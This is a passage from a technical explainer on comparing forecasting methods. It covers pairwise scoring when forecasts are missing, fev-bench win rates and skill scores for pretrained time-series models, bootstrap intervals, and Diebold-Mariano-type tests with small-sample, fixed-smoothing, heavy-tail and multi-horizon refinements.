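Suppose A produced no three-month forecasts from the first four origins, perhaps because the software failed, and that the months it missed were hard to forecast. B's MAE was 250 at those four origins and 173.5 at the other eight, which gives the average of 199 in the table. A's MAE at the eight origins it covered was 177. A table of averages would therefore show A ahead by 22 units, although B's MAE was 3.5 units lower on the eight origins they share.

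The simplest remedy is to compare each pair of methods only on the cases both forecast. The evaluation of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many research teams, took this approach because teams joined at different times and did not all cover the same places. For methods $j$ and $k$, let $\theta_{jk}$ be the mean error of $j$ divided by the mean error of $k$ over their shared cases. With $M$ methods, the score of $j$ relative to the baseline is

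$$\frac{\theta_j}{\theta_\beta},\qquad \theta_j=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{M}\theta_{jk}\right)^{1/M}$$

If no forecasts are missing, this reduces to the mean error of $j$ divided by the mean error of the baseline. If some are missing, each ratio uses a different set of cases, but the two methods in a ratio are always compared on the same cases.

Pairwise comparison removes differences in difficulty, but it can't show how a method would have done on the cases it skipped. A's error is 5.5% higher than B's over all 12 origins but only 2.0% higher over the eight they share, because the four A missed are the ones where it does worst relative to B. A team that submits forecasts only when it feels confident would benefit in the same way.

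A related problem arises when models are scored against different opponents. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that adds new data over time, scores each model by its win rate, the share of comparisons with eligible opponents in which it has the lower error. The pretrained model Chronos-2 scores 0.668 in the ranking by squared error and 0.634 in the ranking of predicted distributions, but the paper warns against comparing such scores across rankings because the opponents differ.

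### How fev-bench combines 100 tasks

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 100 forecasting tasks into two summary scores with confidence intervals. The tasks come from 96 datasets in seven domains, and 46 include covariates (extra inputs such as prices or weather). Several of the researchers also developed Chronos-2, which came first in the evaluation.

Each task has a single horizon, such as 168 hours for hourly energy demand, because reusing one dataset at several horizons creates correlated tasks that add little information. Each task has 1 to 20 test windows. The error $E_{rj}$ of model $j$ on task $r$ is its MASE, averaged over the task's series, steps and windows. The researchers score probabilistic forecasts with the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which applies the same scaling to errors in nine predicted quantiles.

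With $R$ tasks and $M$ models, the average win rate is

$$W_j=\frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\mathbf{1}[E_{rj}<E_{rk}]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[E_{rj}=E_{rk}]\right)$$

This is the chance that model $j$ beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with ties counted as half. The skill score uses the geometric mean of error ratios to the seasonal naive forecast $\beta$,

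$$S_j=1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}};\,0.01,\,100\right)\right)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. Without it, one perfect forecast would send the logarithm to minus infinity and give the model a perfect score regardless of its other forecasts. The choice of baseline is guaranteed not to affect the order of the models only if no ratio is clipped. Even with clipping, one extreme task can still change the score substantially. If a model with a skill score of 30% went from a typical ratio of 0.7 to a ratio of 100 on one task out of 100, its score would fall to about 26%.

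The table shows results for six of the 21 models, in percent. TabPFN-TS adapts a model designed for ordinary data tables, and the statistical ensemble combines four classical methods.

| Model | Win rate, MASE | Skill, MASE | Win rate, SQL | Skill, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2 | 35.5 | 91.4 | 47.3 |
| TiRex | 77.0 | 30.0 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1 | 30.2 | 79.6 | 42.2 |
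| TabPFN-TS | 63.9 | 29.8 | 69.7 | 41.5 |
| Statistical ensemble | 47.7 | 16.4 | 45.5 | 20.7 |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0 | 0.0 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

On scaled error, TiRex has a slightly higher win rate than TimesFM-2.5 (77.0 against 76.1) but a slightly lower skill score (30.0 against 30.2). The win rate covers 2,000 comparisons (100 tasks with 20 rivals each), so the 0.9-point gap is about 18 comparisons. The skill scores imply that TimesFM-2.5's typical error is about 0.3% lower than TiRex's. An error 24% lower on one task and equal on the other 99 would produce that whole gap, so removing one dataset can reorder methods this close.

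The two scores diverge more for TabPFN-TS, which is 13 points behind TiRex on win rate but only 0.2 behind on skill. It must lose many tasks narrowly and make large gains on others. On SQL, the classical method AutoETS has a slightly higher win rate than the machine-learning method LightGBM (33.0% against 31.8%), but its skill score is −26.8%, against 21.0% for LightGBM, because its errors on some tasks are very large.

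When a model crashes or runs out of time, Shchur and colleagues fill in the seasonal naive error for that task rather than drop it, because scores are comparable only over the same tasks. If a model's developers report having trained on a dataset, they replace the model's results on that dataset with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. This affected 10% of TimesFM-2.5's tasks and 1% of TiRex's, so TimesFM-2.5's score partly reflects Chronos-Bolt's errors. The researchers also excluded Moirai-2.0, which had too many overlapping tasks, and dropped the ten tasks with overlap for any remaining model. TiRex's SQL skill lead over TimesFM-2.5 then fell from 0.4 points to 0.1.

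### What the intervals cover

The researchers calculate 95% confidence intervals with a bootstrap. They draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, recompute the scores, and repeat this 1,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results and shows how much a comparison would vary if the benchmark had contained a different selection of similar tasks.

They report intervals only for comparisons between two models, such as the share of tasks on which TiRex beats TimesFM-2.5. Each draw contains the same tasks for both models, so a task hard for both has little effect on the comparison. Separate intervals for each model's score can mislead. *Chronos-2* (2026) gives TimesFM-2.5 an SQL skill score of 42.3% with an interval from 37.9% to 47.4%, which includes Chronos-2's score of 47.3%. A paired test on the same 100 tasks nevertheless gave a p-value below one in a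 million for Chronos-2's advantage.

The SQL intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap heavily, and Shchur and colleagues conclude that either could be second best. With 100 tasks, it is hard to tell which of two similarly accurate models is better. *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that TiRex's successor beat Chronos-2 on 51% of tasks by SQL, with an interval from 41% to 60%, which is about the uncertainty in the share of heads from 100 tosses of a fair coin.

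The bootstrap resamples tasks but not the test windows within them, because each task enters as one error averaged over its windows. Luck in the choice of windows adds to the differences between tasks and so widens the interval somewhat, but the interval can't show whether a model's lead on a particular task would last into another period. The firm's original comparison has a single product and so only one task. Every resample is therefore identical and the interval has zero width, even though the 12 monthly differences between A and B ranged from −19 to 41.

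Resampling tasks also assumes that they are independent. Judging by their names, the 100 tasks come from about 60 sources. The electricity-transformer data supply four tasks, at 15-minute, hourly, daily and weekly frequency, and the Texas grid operator's data supply another four. A model that suits one version of a dataset probably suits the others, so the intervals are likely too narrow. A shock that hit many series at once, such as the pandemic, would also make them too narrow.

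Weighting offers a partial check. When Shchur and colleagues gave each domain or each frequency group equal total weight, the order by SQL win rate hardly changed. The clearest exception was the statistical ensemble, which overtook TFT, a neural network, when frequency groups had equal weight, with a win rate of 52.7% against 45.5%. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), a report on pretrained models from the French company Mistral, uses a different correction for the industrial benchmark IND-Eval. It takes the geometric mean within each dataset and then across datasets, so a dataset with ten tasks counts the same as a dataset with one.

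### The leaderboard in late 2026

Newer models score higher than every model in the original *fev-bench* results. The *Timestral* report lists these skill scores, in percent, as of 15 October 2026.

| Model | Skill, MASE | Skill, SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 39.49 | 50.39 |
| Timestral-123M | 39.19 | 50.18 |
| t0-gamma | 37.99 | 49.42 |
| TimesFM-3 | 37.82 | 48.99 |
| Chronos-2 | 35.50 | 47.28 |
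| TiRex-2 | 33.74 | 45.50 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.20 | 42.20 |
| TiRex | 30.01 | 42.58 |

The best Timestral model's scaled error is about 2.4% lower than that of t0-gamma, the best model from another developer. Six weeks earlier, Jain and Sen (2026) had reported in *TimesFM-3* that Google's new model had the best average rank among pretrained models on *fev-bench*. When every model runs on every task, average rank and average win rate put the models in the same order, since $W_j = 1-(\text{rank}_j-1)/(M-1)$. In the original MASE results, TiRex's win rate of 77.0% corresponds to an average rank of 5.6 out of 21, and TimesFM-2.5's 76.1% corresponds to 5.8.

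The choice of scaling changes these scores by more than the gaps between the leading systems. *TimeRSI* (2026), which uses an AI agent to run pretrained forecasting models, reports a skill score of 34.63% on MASE and 38.58% on WAPE for the same forecasts on the same 100 tasks. Scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same metric.

Training overlap is a further reason for caution, because the benchmark relies on developers to report it. Hyndman, in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, argues that public leaderboard scores are becoming unreliable for this reason, and advises readers to run a rolling-origin evaluation on their own data. A firm that did this with its own sales history would also avoid having to weight 100 tasks that have little to do with its products.

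## Testing the gap between two methods at one horizon

At three months, method A has an MAE of 210 in the firm's original table and method B has 199. The gap of 11 units is the mean of 12 loss differentials, one per forecast origin. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether two equally accurate methods could easily have produced a gap that large by dividing this mean by its standard error, adjusted for correlation between neighbouring differentials.

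### The variance of the mean differential

Write $d_1,\dots,d_n$ for the differentials at one horizon (A's absolute error minus B's) and $\bar d$ for their mean. The variance of the mean is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of differentials, divided by $n^2$. If the covariance of two differentials depends only on how far apart their origins are, this simplifies to

$$\text{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\gamma_j\right]$$

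$\gamma_0$ is the variance of a single differential, and $\gamma_j$, the autocovariance at lag $j$, is the covariance of two differentials whose origins are $j$ months apart. If the differentials are independent, the variance of their mean is $\gamma_0/n$. Positive autocovariances make it larger, because 12 positively correlated results provide less evidence than 12 independent ones. In a long series, the factor $1-j/n$ is close to one at lags where $\gamma_j$ is not negligible, so the bracket is close to the long-run variance, $\omega^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j\ge1}\gamma_j$.

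The analyst can't estimate 11 autocovariances reliably from 12 numbers, so the sum has to stop somewhere. The overlap between forecasts suggests where. A good three-month forecast misses only because of what happens in the three months after its origin. Forecasts from neighbouring origins share two of those months, forecasts from origins two months apart share one, and forecasts from origins three months apart share none. Differentials three or more months apart should therefore be uncorrelated. For a horizon of $h$ steps, the same reasoning keeps $h-1$ lags:

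$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad \hat\gamma_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=j+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d)$$

### The statistic for A and B

The test statistic is the mean differential divided by its estimated standard error.

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}$$

If the two methods have the same expected loss and $n$ is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed the test for almost any measure of loss, and for forecast errors that are non-normal, correlated over time or correlated between the two methods. According to Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, *Econometrica* rejected the paper with a short report expressing bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. Another journal published it in 1995, and the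 test became one of the most widely used in forecasting.

For A and B, subtracting the mean of 11 from each of the 12 differentials leaves 20, 30, 10, 0, −20, −30, −10, 10, 20, 0, −20 and −10. Squaring these and adding the squares gives the lag-0 sum. Multiplying each value by the next one and adding the products gives the lag-1 sum, and longer lags pair values further apart in the same way.

| Lag | Sum of products | Autocovariance (sum ÷ 12) |
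|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,800 | 316.7 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 175.0 |
| 2 | −700 | −58.3 |

With $h=3$, the long-run variance is 316.7 + 2 × (175.0 − 58.3) = 550. The standard error is the square root of 550/12, or 6.77 units, and the statistic is 11/6.77 = 1.62. The two-sided p-value from the normal distribution is about 0.10.

An analyst who ignored the autocorrelation would use 316.7 in place of 550. The standard error would fall to 5.14, the statistic would rise to 2.14, and the p-value would be about 0.03. Treating the differentials as independent would be enough to make B's lead statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

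Diebold points out that regressing the differentials on a constant, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation, gives the same statistic. Most statistical software can do this. The analyst can then add another variable, such as an indicator for months with a promotion, to test whether the gap depends on it. Packages differ in how many lags they include and how they weight them, so the analyst should report both settings.

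### The correction for small samples

Even with the right lags, 12 differentials give a variance estimate that is too low on average. The analyst measures deviations from the sample mean, which is always closer to the sample than the true mean is. Suppose the differentials were in fact independent. The expected value of $\hat\gamma_0$ would be $\gamma_0(n-1)/n$, and the expected value of each later autocovariance would be $-\gamma_0(n-j)/n^2$ instead of zero. Adding them up gives

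$$E[\hat\omega^2]=\gamma_0\cdot\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}=\gamma_0\cdot\frac{(n-h)(n-h+1)}{n^2}$$

For 12 forecasts at a three-month horizon, the fraction is 7.5/12 = 0.625, so the estimate would be 37.5% too low on average. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) proposed multiplying the Diebold-Mariano statistic by the square root of this fraction. They also replaced the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution that has $n-1$ degrees of freedom and wider tails.

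For A and B, the corrected statistic is 1.62 × 0.791 = 1.28, and the p-value on 11 degrees of freedom is about 0.23. The corrected standard error is 8.56, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the expected gap from about −8 to 30 units. B is the better guess at this horizon, and its true advantage could be as large as 14% of A's error. However, the results from these 12 origins are also consistent with A being slightly more accurate.

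### When the variance estimate turns negative

The estimate $\hat\omega^2$ can be negative, even though a true variance can't. Suppose the same 12 differentials had come from five-month forecasts, so that the formula called for four lags. The autocovariances at lags three and four are −175.0 and −141.7. Including lag three reduces the estimated long-run variance from 550 to 200, and including lag four reduces it to −83, so the statistic would require the square root of a negative number. With three lags the test is computable but misleading, because the standard error drops to 4.1 and the uncorrected statistic rises to 2.7.

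Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often the long-run variance estimate is negative. In simulations at a horizon of six steps, it was negative over 40% of the time with eight forecasts, about 20% with 16, and rarely with 64. They also simulated a setting resembling a published study of euro-area inflation, which had 21 forecasts at a horizon of 12 quarters, and about a third of the estimates were negative.

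Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and so always rejects equal accuracy. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, a test using this rule with a nominal error rate of 10% rejected a true hypothesis almost half the time in the worst cases. Counting every negative estimate as a failure to reject lowered the worst rates to about 16%, but made real differences harder to detect. Bartlett weights prevent negative estimates by shrinking the autocovariances more at longer lags, but with the usual critical values, the false rejection rate could still approach 50%.

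The twelve-month column of the sales table has a related problem. With 12 origins and a horizon of 12, the variance formula includes all 11 available lags. The sum of all the sample autocovariances is the squared sum of the deviations from the mean, divided by $n$. Those deviations sum to zero, so the estimated variance is zero whatever the data. The small-sample factor $(n-h)(n-h+1)/n^2$ is also zero. C's 32-unit lead over B at twelve months is the largest gap between those two methods in the table, but the standard test can't be applied to it without more origins.

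### Critical values for a noisy variance estimate

The normal approximation treats the long-run variance as known, but a short test gives only a rough estimate of it. When that estimate is too low, the statistic is too high. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, use critical values that allow for the noise in the variance estimate, for two different estimators.

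One estimator uses Bartlett weights. With a bandwidth of $M$, the autocovariance at lag $j$ gets a weight of $1-j/M$, and lags of $M$ or more get none. The critical value depends on $b=M/n$, the bandwidth as a share of the sample. For a two-sided 5% test it is approximately

$$1.96+2.9694\,b+0.4160\,b^2-0.5324\,b^3$$

Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting $M$ to the square root of $n$, rounded down. For the 12 sales differentials, $M$ is 3 and $b$ is 0.25, so the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.72. The weights are two-thirds at lag one and one-third at lag two, the variance is 511, and the statistic is 1.69.

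The other estimator breaks the series of differentials into waves of different lengths and measures how much each contributes to the variation. Slow waves matter most for the variance of the mean, so it averages the contributions of only the $m$ slowest ones:

$$\hat\omega_m^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_t\,e^{-2\pi i jt/n}\right|^2$$

The statistic follows a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. The recommended $m$ is the cube root of $n$, rounded down, which is 2 for the sales data. The wave that completes one cycle in 12 months contributes 303. The wave that completes two contributes more, 1,425, because B's lead rose and fell twice over the test. Their average is 864, which gives a statistic of 1.30 and a p-value of 0.26 with four degrees of freedom.

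The table shows all five calculations for the same 12 differentials.

| Method | Standard error | Statistic | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for autocorrelation | 5.14 | 2.14 | 0.03 | 1 to 21 |
| Diebold-Mariano, two lags | 6.77 | 1.62 | 0.10 | −2 to 24 |
| With small-sample correction | 8.56 | 1.28 | 0.23 | −8 to 30 |
| Bartlett weights, wider critical value | 6.53 | 1.69 | above 0.10 | −7 to 29 |
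| Two slowest waves, t distribution | 8.49 | 1.30 | 0.26 | −13 to 35 |

The choice of $m$ still matters in a test this short. Using only the slowest wave would give a statistic of 2.19 on two degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.16. B is not significantly better at the 5% level in any of the last three rows.

Coroneo and Iacone tested their approach on 10,000 simulated comparisons between two equally accurate one-step-ahead forecasts. The $h-1$ rule includes no lags at that horizon, although the simulated errors could be autocorrelated. With 120 forecasts and an autocorrelation of 0.8, the standard test rejected equal accuracy 13% of the time instead of 5%, and it rejected even more often with 40 forecasts. Adding Bartlett weights but keeping the normal critical values removed only part of the excess. Both of the new versions rejected close to 5% of the time. With 120 forecasts, when one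 method was more accurate and the errors were not autocorrelated, the new tests detected the difference almost as often as the standard test.

The simulated autocorrelation is realistic because real forecasts often break the assumption behind the $h-1$ rule. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2021) lists several reasons, including forecasts that make poor use of information and comparisons with a naive benchmark. The seasonal naive forecast in the sales example is such a benchmark. Even its one-month errors contain a whole year of changes in sales, so they are likely to be autocorrelated. The paper also shows that the test becomes less able to detect real differences as the dependence grows.

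Harvey and colleagues found that the slow-wave test was the best overall for horizons beyond one step. Its false rejection rate stayed below 12% at a nominal 10% in nearly all their settings, and its variance estimate couldn't be negative. At one step ahead, the small-sample-corrected Diebold-Mariano test was better, detecting real differences about 15 percentage points more often in the smallest samples. Their one-step errors had no autocorrelation, so an analyst should first check the loss differentials for autocorrelation and use the slow-wave test if they find any.

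### A test with no bandwidth to choose

Another approach avoids estimating the long-run variance. Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-Normalized Tests for Multistep Conditional Predictive Ability*, add up the deviations from the mean one at a time and divide by the range of this running total. More dependence between neighbours makes the running total wander further, so the range scales with the unknown long-run standard deviation, which then cancels out of the ratio:

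$$Q=\frac{n\,\bar d^{\,2}}{R^2},\qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\max_k S_k-\min_k S_k\right),\qquad S_k=\sum_{t=1}^{k}(d_t-\bar d)$$

For the sales differentials, the running total rises to 60, falls to zero, rises to 30 and ends at zero, so $R^2$ is 300 and $Q$ is 1,452/300 = 4.84. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 3.07, so this test rejects equal accuracy, unlike the others.

That result deserves little weight. The critical value assumes that the running total is observed continuously. Twelve points miss some of its peaks and troughs, which makes the range too small. The smallest sample that Chen and Lai simulated was 50, and even then this version of the test rejected a true hypothesis 9% to 11% of the time, instead of 5%, at a horizon of two steps. Their preferred version, which also multiplies each differential by a variable known at the forecast origin, rejected about 6% of the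 time. It tests both whether the two methods are equally accurate on average and whether that variable predicts which method will do better.

In the same simulations, a Diebold-Mariano test with the default settings of a common R package rejected about 13% of the time with 50 forecasts and still about 10% with 400. The paper attributes these excess rejections to longer horizons and more persistent data. But in its tables the test did slightly better at three steps than at two, so the horizon alone can't explain them.

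### Professional forecasters decade by decade

Coroneo and Iacone applied the tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. They compared the panel's median forecast with a naive forecast of no change, using squared errors, for the current quarter and each of the next four. The data cover 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, which they also split into three decades of 40 quarters.

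In the table, the figure before the slash is the number of horizons, out of five, at which the survey was significantly better at the 5% level by the standard test. The figure after the slash is the same count for the slow-wave test.

| Variable | 1987–1996 | 1997–2006 | 2007–2016 | All 120 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 4 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 2 |
| Inflation | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
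| Unemployment rate | 3 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 5 / 4 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 |

Over the three decades, the standard test gave 27 significant results in 60 comparisons and the slow-wave test gave 10. The clearest case is the current-quarter unemployment rate in 2007–2016, where the standard statistic was 2.83. The differentials had an autocorrelation of 0.67 at lag one, mostly because the no-change forecast kept missing in the same direction. The statistic fell to 1.81 with Bartlett weights and to 1.57 with the slow-wave estimate.

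Coroneo and Iacone conclude that the survey's apparent skill was partly spurious. That is fair for individual decades, but the counts make the evidence look weaker than it is. The survey had the lower average loss in 59 of the 60 comparisons. For unemployment over the full period, all five slow-wave statistics were between 1.86 and 2.20, below the 5% critical value of 2.31 but significant at 10%. The survey probably forecast unemployment better than a no-change rule, but 40 quarters were too few to establish it.

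They also tested the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, with 44 quarterly observations and horizons of one, two and five years for growth and inflation. Under the standard test, three of the six comparisons favoured the survey at the 10% level. One remained significant with Bartlett weights and wider critical values, and none did with the slow-wave test.

### Comparing forecasts or comparing models

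The tests above take every forecast as given, which suits survey forecasts. But most users of the Diebold-Mariano test apply it to forecasts from models they estimated themselves, and econometricians have argued for three decades about what the result means in that case.

Diebold takes the strictest position, that the test compares only forecasts, so it doesn't matter how they were produced. This helps when a vendor won't disclose its model or when there is no model. The test requires only that the loss differential have a constant mean, a constant variance and autocovariances that depend only on the lag. An analyst can check this by plotting the differentials and testing them for trends and breaks.

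Diebold argues that researchers who want to know which model describes the data better should use all the data and penalize complexity, because holding back a test period wastes observations. For linear models with normal errors, two common criteria are equivalent to multiplying the in-sample mean squared error by a factor that grows with the number of parameters $k$. With $T$ observations, this factor is $e^{2k/T}$ for the Akaike criterion and $T^{k/T}$ for the Schwarz criterion. For a model with five parameters fitted to 73 months, these factors raise the mean squared error by 15% and 34%, respectively.

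Hansen and Timmermann's *Comment*, published in 2015 with the journal version of Diebold's paper, defends the test period as protection against searching through many models. Suppose a researcher adds $k$ useless predictors to a regression with an error variance of one. The in-sample sum of squared errors falls by $k$ on average, because the fitted coefficients pick up noise. On new data the sum rises by $k$ on average, because the noise is different. A useless model is therefore less likely to look good on the test period than in-sample.

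One simulation searched every model with four predictors from a larger pool, none of which had any real effect. In-sample, a single model had a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a set margin, but with a pool of 25 predictors the chance that at least one model would do so exceeded 70%. Out-of-sample, that chance reached 5% only when the pool had 20 predictors, which makes 4,845 different models.

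Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that this protection has limits. Researchers who try several start dates for the test period and report the most favourable result can more than quadruple a 5% false rejection rate. The firm avoided this problem by fixing the test months before running any method.

The firm wants to know which procedure, including the monthly refit and the choice of settings, will forecast better next year, not which model of its sales is true. A full-sample criterion can't be used for a method without a likelihood, and the usual versions measure one-step fit by squared error, while the firm needs to compare absolute errors several months ahead. A test period is therefore better here, even though it uses up data.

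### Nested models and estimated parameters

Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. Suppose B is A with an added promotion effect, and promotions have no effect on sales. As the training data grows, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero and the two forecasts converge. The differentials and their variance also shrink to zero, and the statistic no longer follows a normal distribution.

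The two solutions test different hypotheses, which Clark and McCracken (2010) compare in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*. Work that began with West (1996) tests whether two models would be equally accurate at their true parameter values, and adjusts the test for estimation error. Giacomini and White (2006) test whether two methods are equally accurate with the parameters they actually estimate. They assume a rolling training window of fixed length, so estimation error never disappears and the differentials keep a positive variance even for nested models.

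The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. If promotions have a tiny real effect, the larger model is better at the true parameter values but can forecast worse in practice, because estimating the effect adds more error than including it removes. Some tests of nested models adjust for this estimation error in the larger model. They are suitable for testing whether promotions have any effect, but they are the wrong tests for choosing the firm's forecasting method.

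Giacomini and White's approach fits the firm's question, but McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which the test statistic grows without limit even though the hypothesis of equal accuracy is true. This can happen when a method is trained once and never updated.

Suppose observations are independent, with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of one. One method always forecasts zero and has an expected squared error of 1.01. The other forecasts the average of 100 training observations. Averaged over training samples, its expected squared error is also 1 + 1/100 = 1.01, so the two methods are equally accurate. But any one study has only one training sample. If that sample's average is 0.15, the second method's expected squared error is 1.0025 throughout the test period, and a long enough test will show it to be better. If the average is −0.05,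 the error is 1.0225, and a long enough test will show it to be worse.

Both results are correct for these forecasts, but neither shows which method would be more accurate after retraining. Researchers also usually train networks only once on the electricity-transformer benchmarks, so a significant gap there applies only to those trained networks. To compare the methods, a researcher would have to retrain both on several periods.

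Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, raise a more basic objection to a stronger hypothesis in Giacomini and White's paper, that the two methods have equal expected loss at every origin, given everything known at the time. With squared error, the algebra shows how demanding this is. For forecasts $f$ and $g$ and an outcome $y$ whose expected value at the origin is $\mu$,

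$$E\left[(y-f)^2-(y-g)^2\right]=(f-g)(f+g-2\mu)$$

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or $\mu$ is exactly halfway between them. For the hypothesis to hold, two separately estimated methods that give different forecasts would have to miss $\mu$ by equal amounts in opposite directions every month. Zhu and Timmermann prove that the hypothesis can't hold with a rolling training window. They also find that tests of equal average accuracy can reject far too often under this approach, and they propose an alternative.

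For the firm, the weaker hypothesis of equal average accuracy is enough. Because the firm refits every month, the differentials reflect many slightly different sets of estimates instead of one, but estimation error still has some influence. A parameter estimated from $R$ observations is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt R$. Over $n$ test forecasts, this can shift the sum of the differentials by an amount proportional to $n/\sqrt R$, while ordinary noise in the sum grows with $\sqrt n$. The ratio of the two is proportional to $\sqrt{n/R}$, so the risk is greatest when a long test follows a short training period. West showed that the shift disappears in some cases when the method trains on the same loss that the test uses, which is another reason for the firm to fit every method by absolute error.

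Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, use the same ratio to build a test for forecasts whose training is unknown. They compute the mean differential over every short window of consecutive forecasts and take the largest absolute value. Within a window of $\tau$ forecasts, the ratio is $\sqrt{\tau/R}$, which is negligible if the window is short enough. The critical values come from extreme value theory because the test statistic is a maximum. The test covers absolute as well as squared error, and it can detect a lead that lasts only part of the test period. However, it needs far more than twelve origins, because each window must be a small part of the test period and still contain enough forecasts for a stable mean.

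### Rare large differences

All the tests so far also need the differentials to have a finite variance. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) studies what happens when the variance is not finite. It describes the tails by an index $\kappa$, where the probability of a differential larger than $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\kappa}$. The variance is infinite if $\kappa$ is below two.

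With symmetric tails, the Diebold-Mariano test worked reasonably well, rejecting a true null hypothesis between 3% and 8% of the time at a nominal 5%. With strongly skewed tails, it rejected it far too often, about 17% of the time at $\kappa=1.5$, about 35% at 1.3 and about 70% at 1.1, and larger samples barely helped.

A small example shows why skewness matters. Suppose a differential is −1 in 99% of months and +99 in the remaining 1%, so its expected value is zero. In a test period of 50 independent months, there is a 61% chance that the large value never occurs. The analyst would see 50 small wins for one method and no losses, and any statistical test would declare that method better. A long enough test period would contain about the right share of large values in this example, but if the variance were infinite, even a long period would still be missing rarer and larger values.

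The paper's remedy is subsampling, which computes the statistic on every run of about $1.5\sqrt n$ consecutive differentials and takes the critical values from the distribution of the results. At $\kappa=1.5$ and 1,000 observations, this reduced the false rejection rate from 18% to 8%. At $\kappa=1.1$ the rate was still 50% with 1,000 observations and 15% with 100,000, so the method helps with moderately heavy tails but not with the worst cases.

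An application to the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar compared ten ways of forecasting a daily risk threshold over 6,333 days. By the standard test, one model that updates its estimate of volatility after each day's return was significantly better than the other nine. With subsampling, the test no longer rejected the hypothesis that simple rolling-window estimates were as good as the more elaborate models.

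Tables of mean absolute error are less exposed to this problem than tables of squared error. For two forecasts $a$ and $b$ of the same outcome $y$,

$$\Big|\,|y-a|-|y-b|\,\Big|\le|a-b|$$

The two absolute errors can't differ by more than the two forecasts do, however extreme the outcome. If A forecasts 1,000 and B forecasts 1,040, the differential between their absolute errors is at most 40 units, even if a one-off order takes sales to 10,000. Their squared errors in that month would differ by about 718,000. The absolute-error differentials can still have heavy tails if the forecasts are sometimes far apart, for example because one method occasionally extrapolates a spike, so the analyst should look at the largest differentials before trusting a p-value.

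## Judging several horizons together

The firm's table has four horizons, so an analyst comparing B with C could run the Diebold-Mariano test once for each. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally accurate methods. If the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%. With 24 horizons it would be 71%.

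The tests aren't independent, because the same months affect all of them. If sales collapse in month 80, the one-month forecast from month 79, the three-month forecast from month 77 and the six-month forecast from month 74 all miss. Correlation of this kind puts the chance of a false finding between 5% and 18.5%. It also makes agreement between columns weaker evidence. One lucky stretch of months could have produced B's lead over C at one, three and six months. If four columns had the same expected gap, the same noise and correlations of 0.7 between their differentials, their average would be about as precise as that of 1.3 independent columns.

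An analyst who wants to know at which horizons a method is better can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With four tests, a p-value must be below 1.25% to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect and still gives four separate answers. To get one answer, the analyst has to decide what "better" means over several horizons.

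### Better at every horizon, or better on average

*Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) defines two kinds of superior predictive ability across horizons. Let $\mu_h$ be the expected loss differential at horizon $h$, here B's absolute error minus C's, so a positive value favours C. C has uniform superior predictive ability if $\mu_h$ is positive at every horizon. It has average superior predictive ability if the weighted average $\sum_h w_h \mu_h$ is positive, where the weights $w_h$ sum to one.

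$$\text{uniform: }\ \min_h\,\mu_h>0,\qquad\qquad \text{average: }\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h\,\mu_h>0$$

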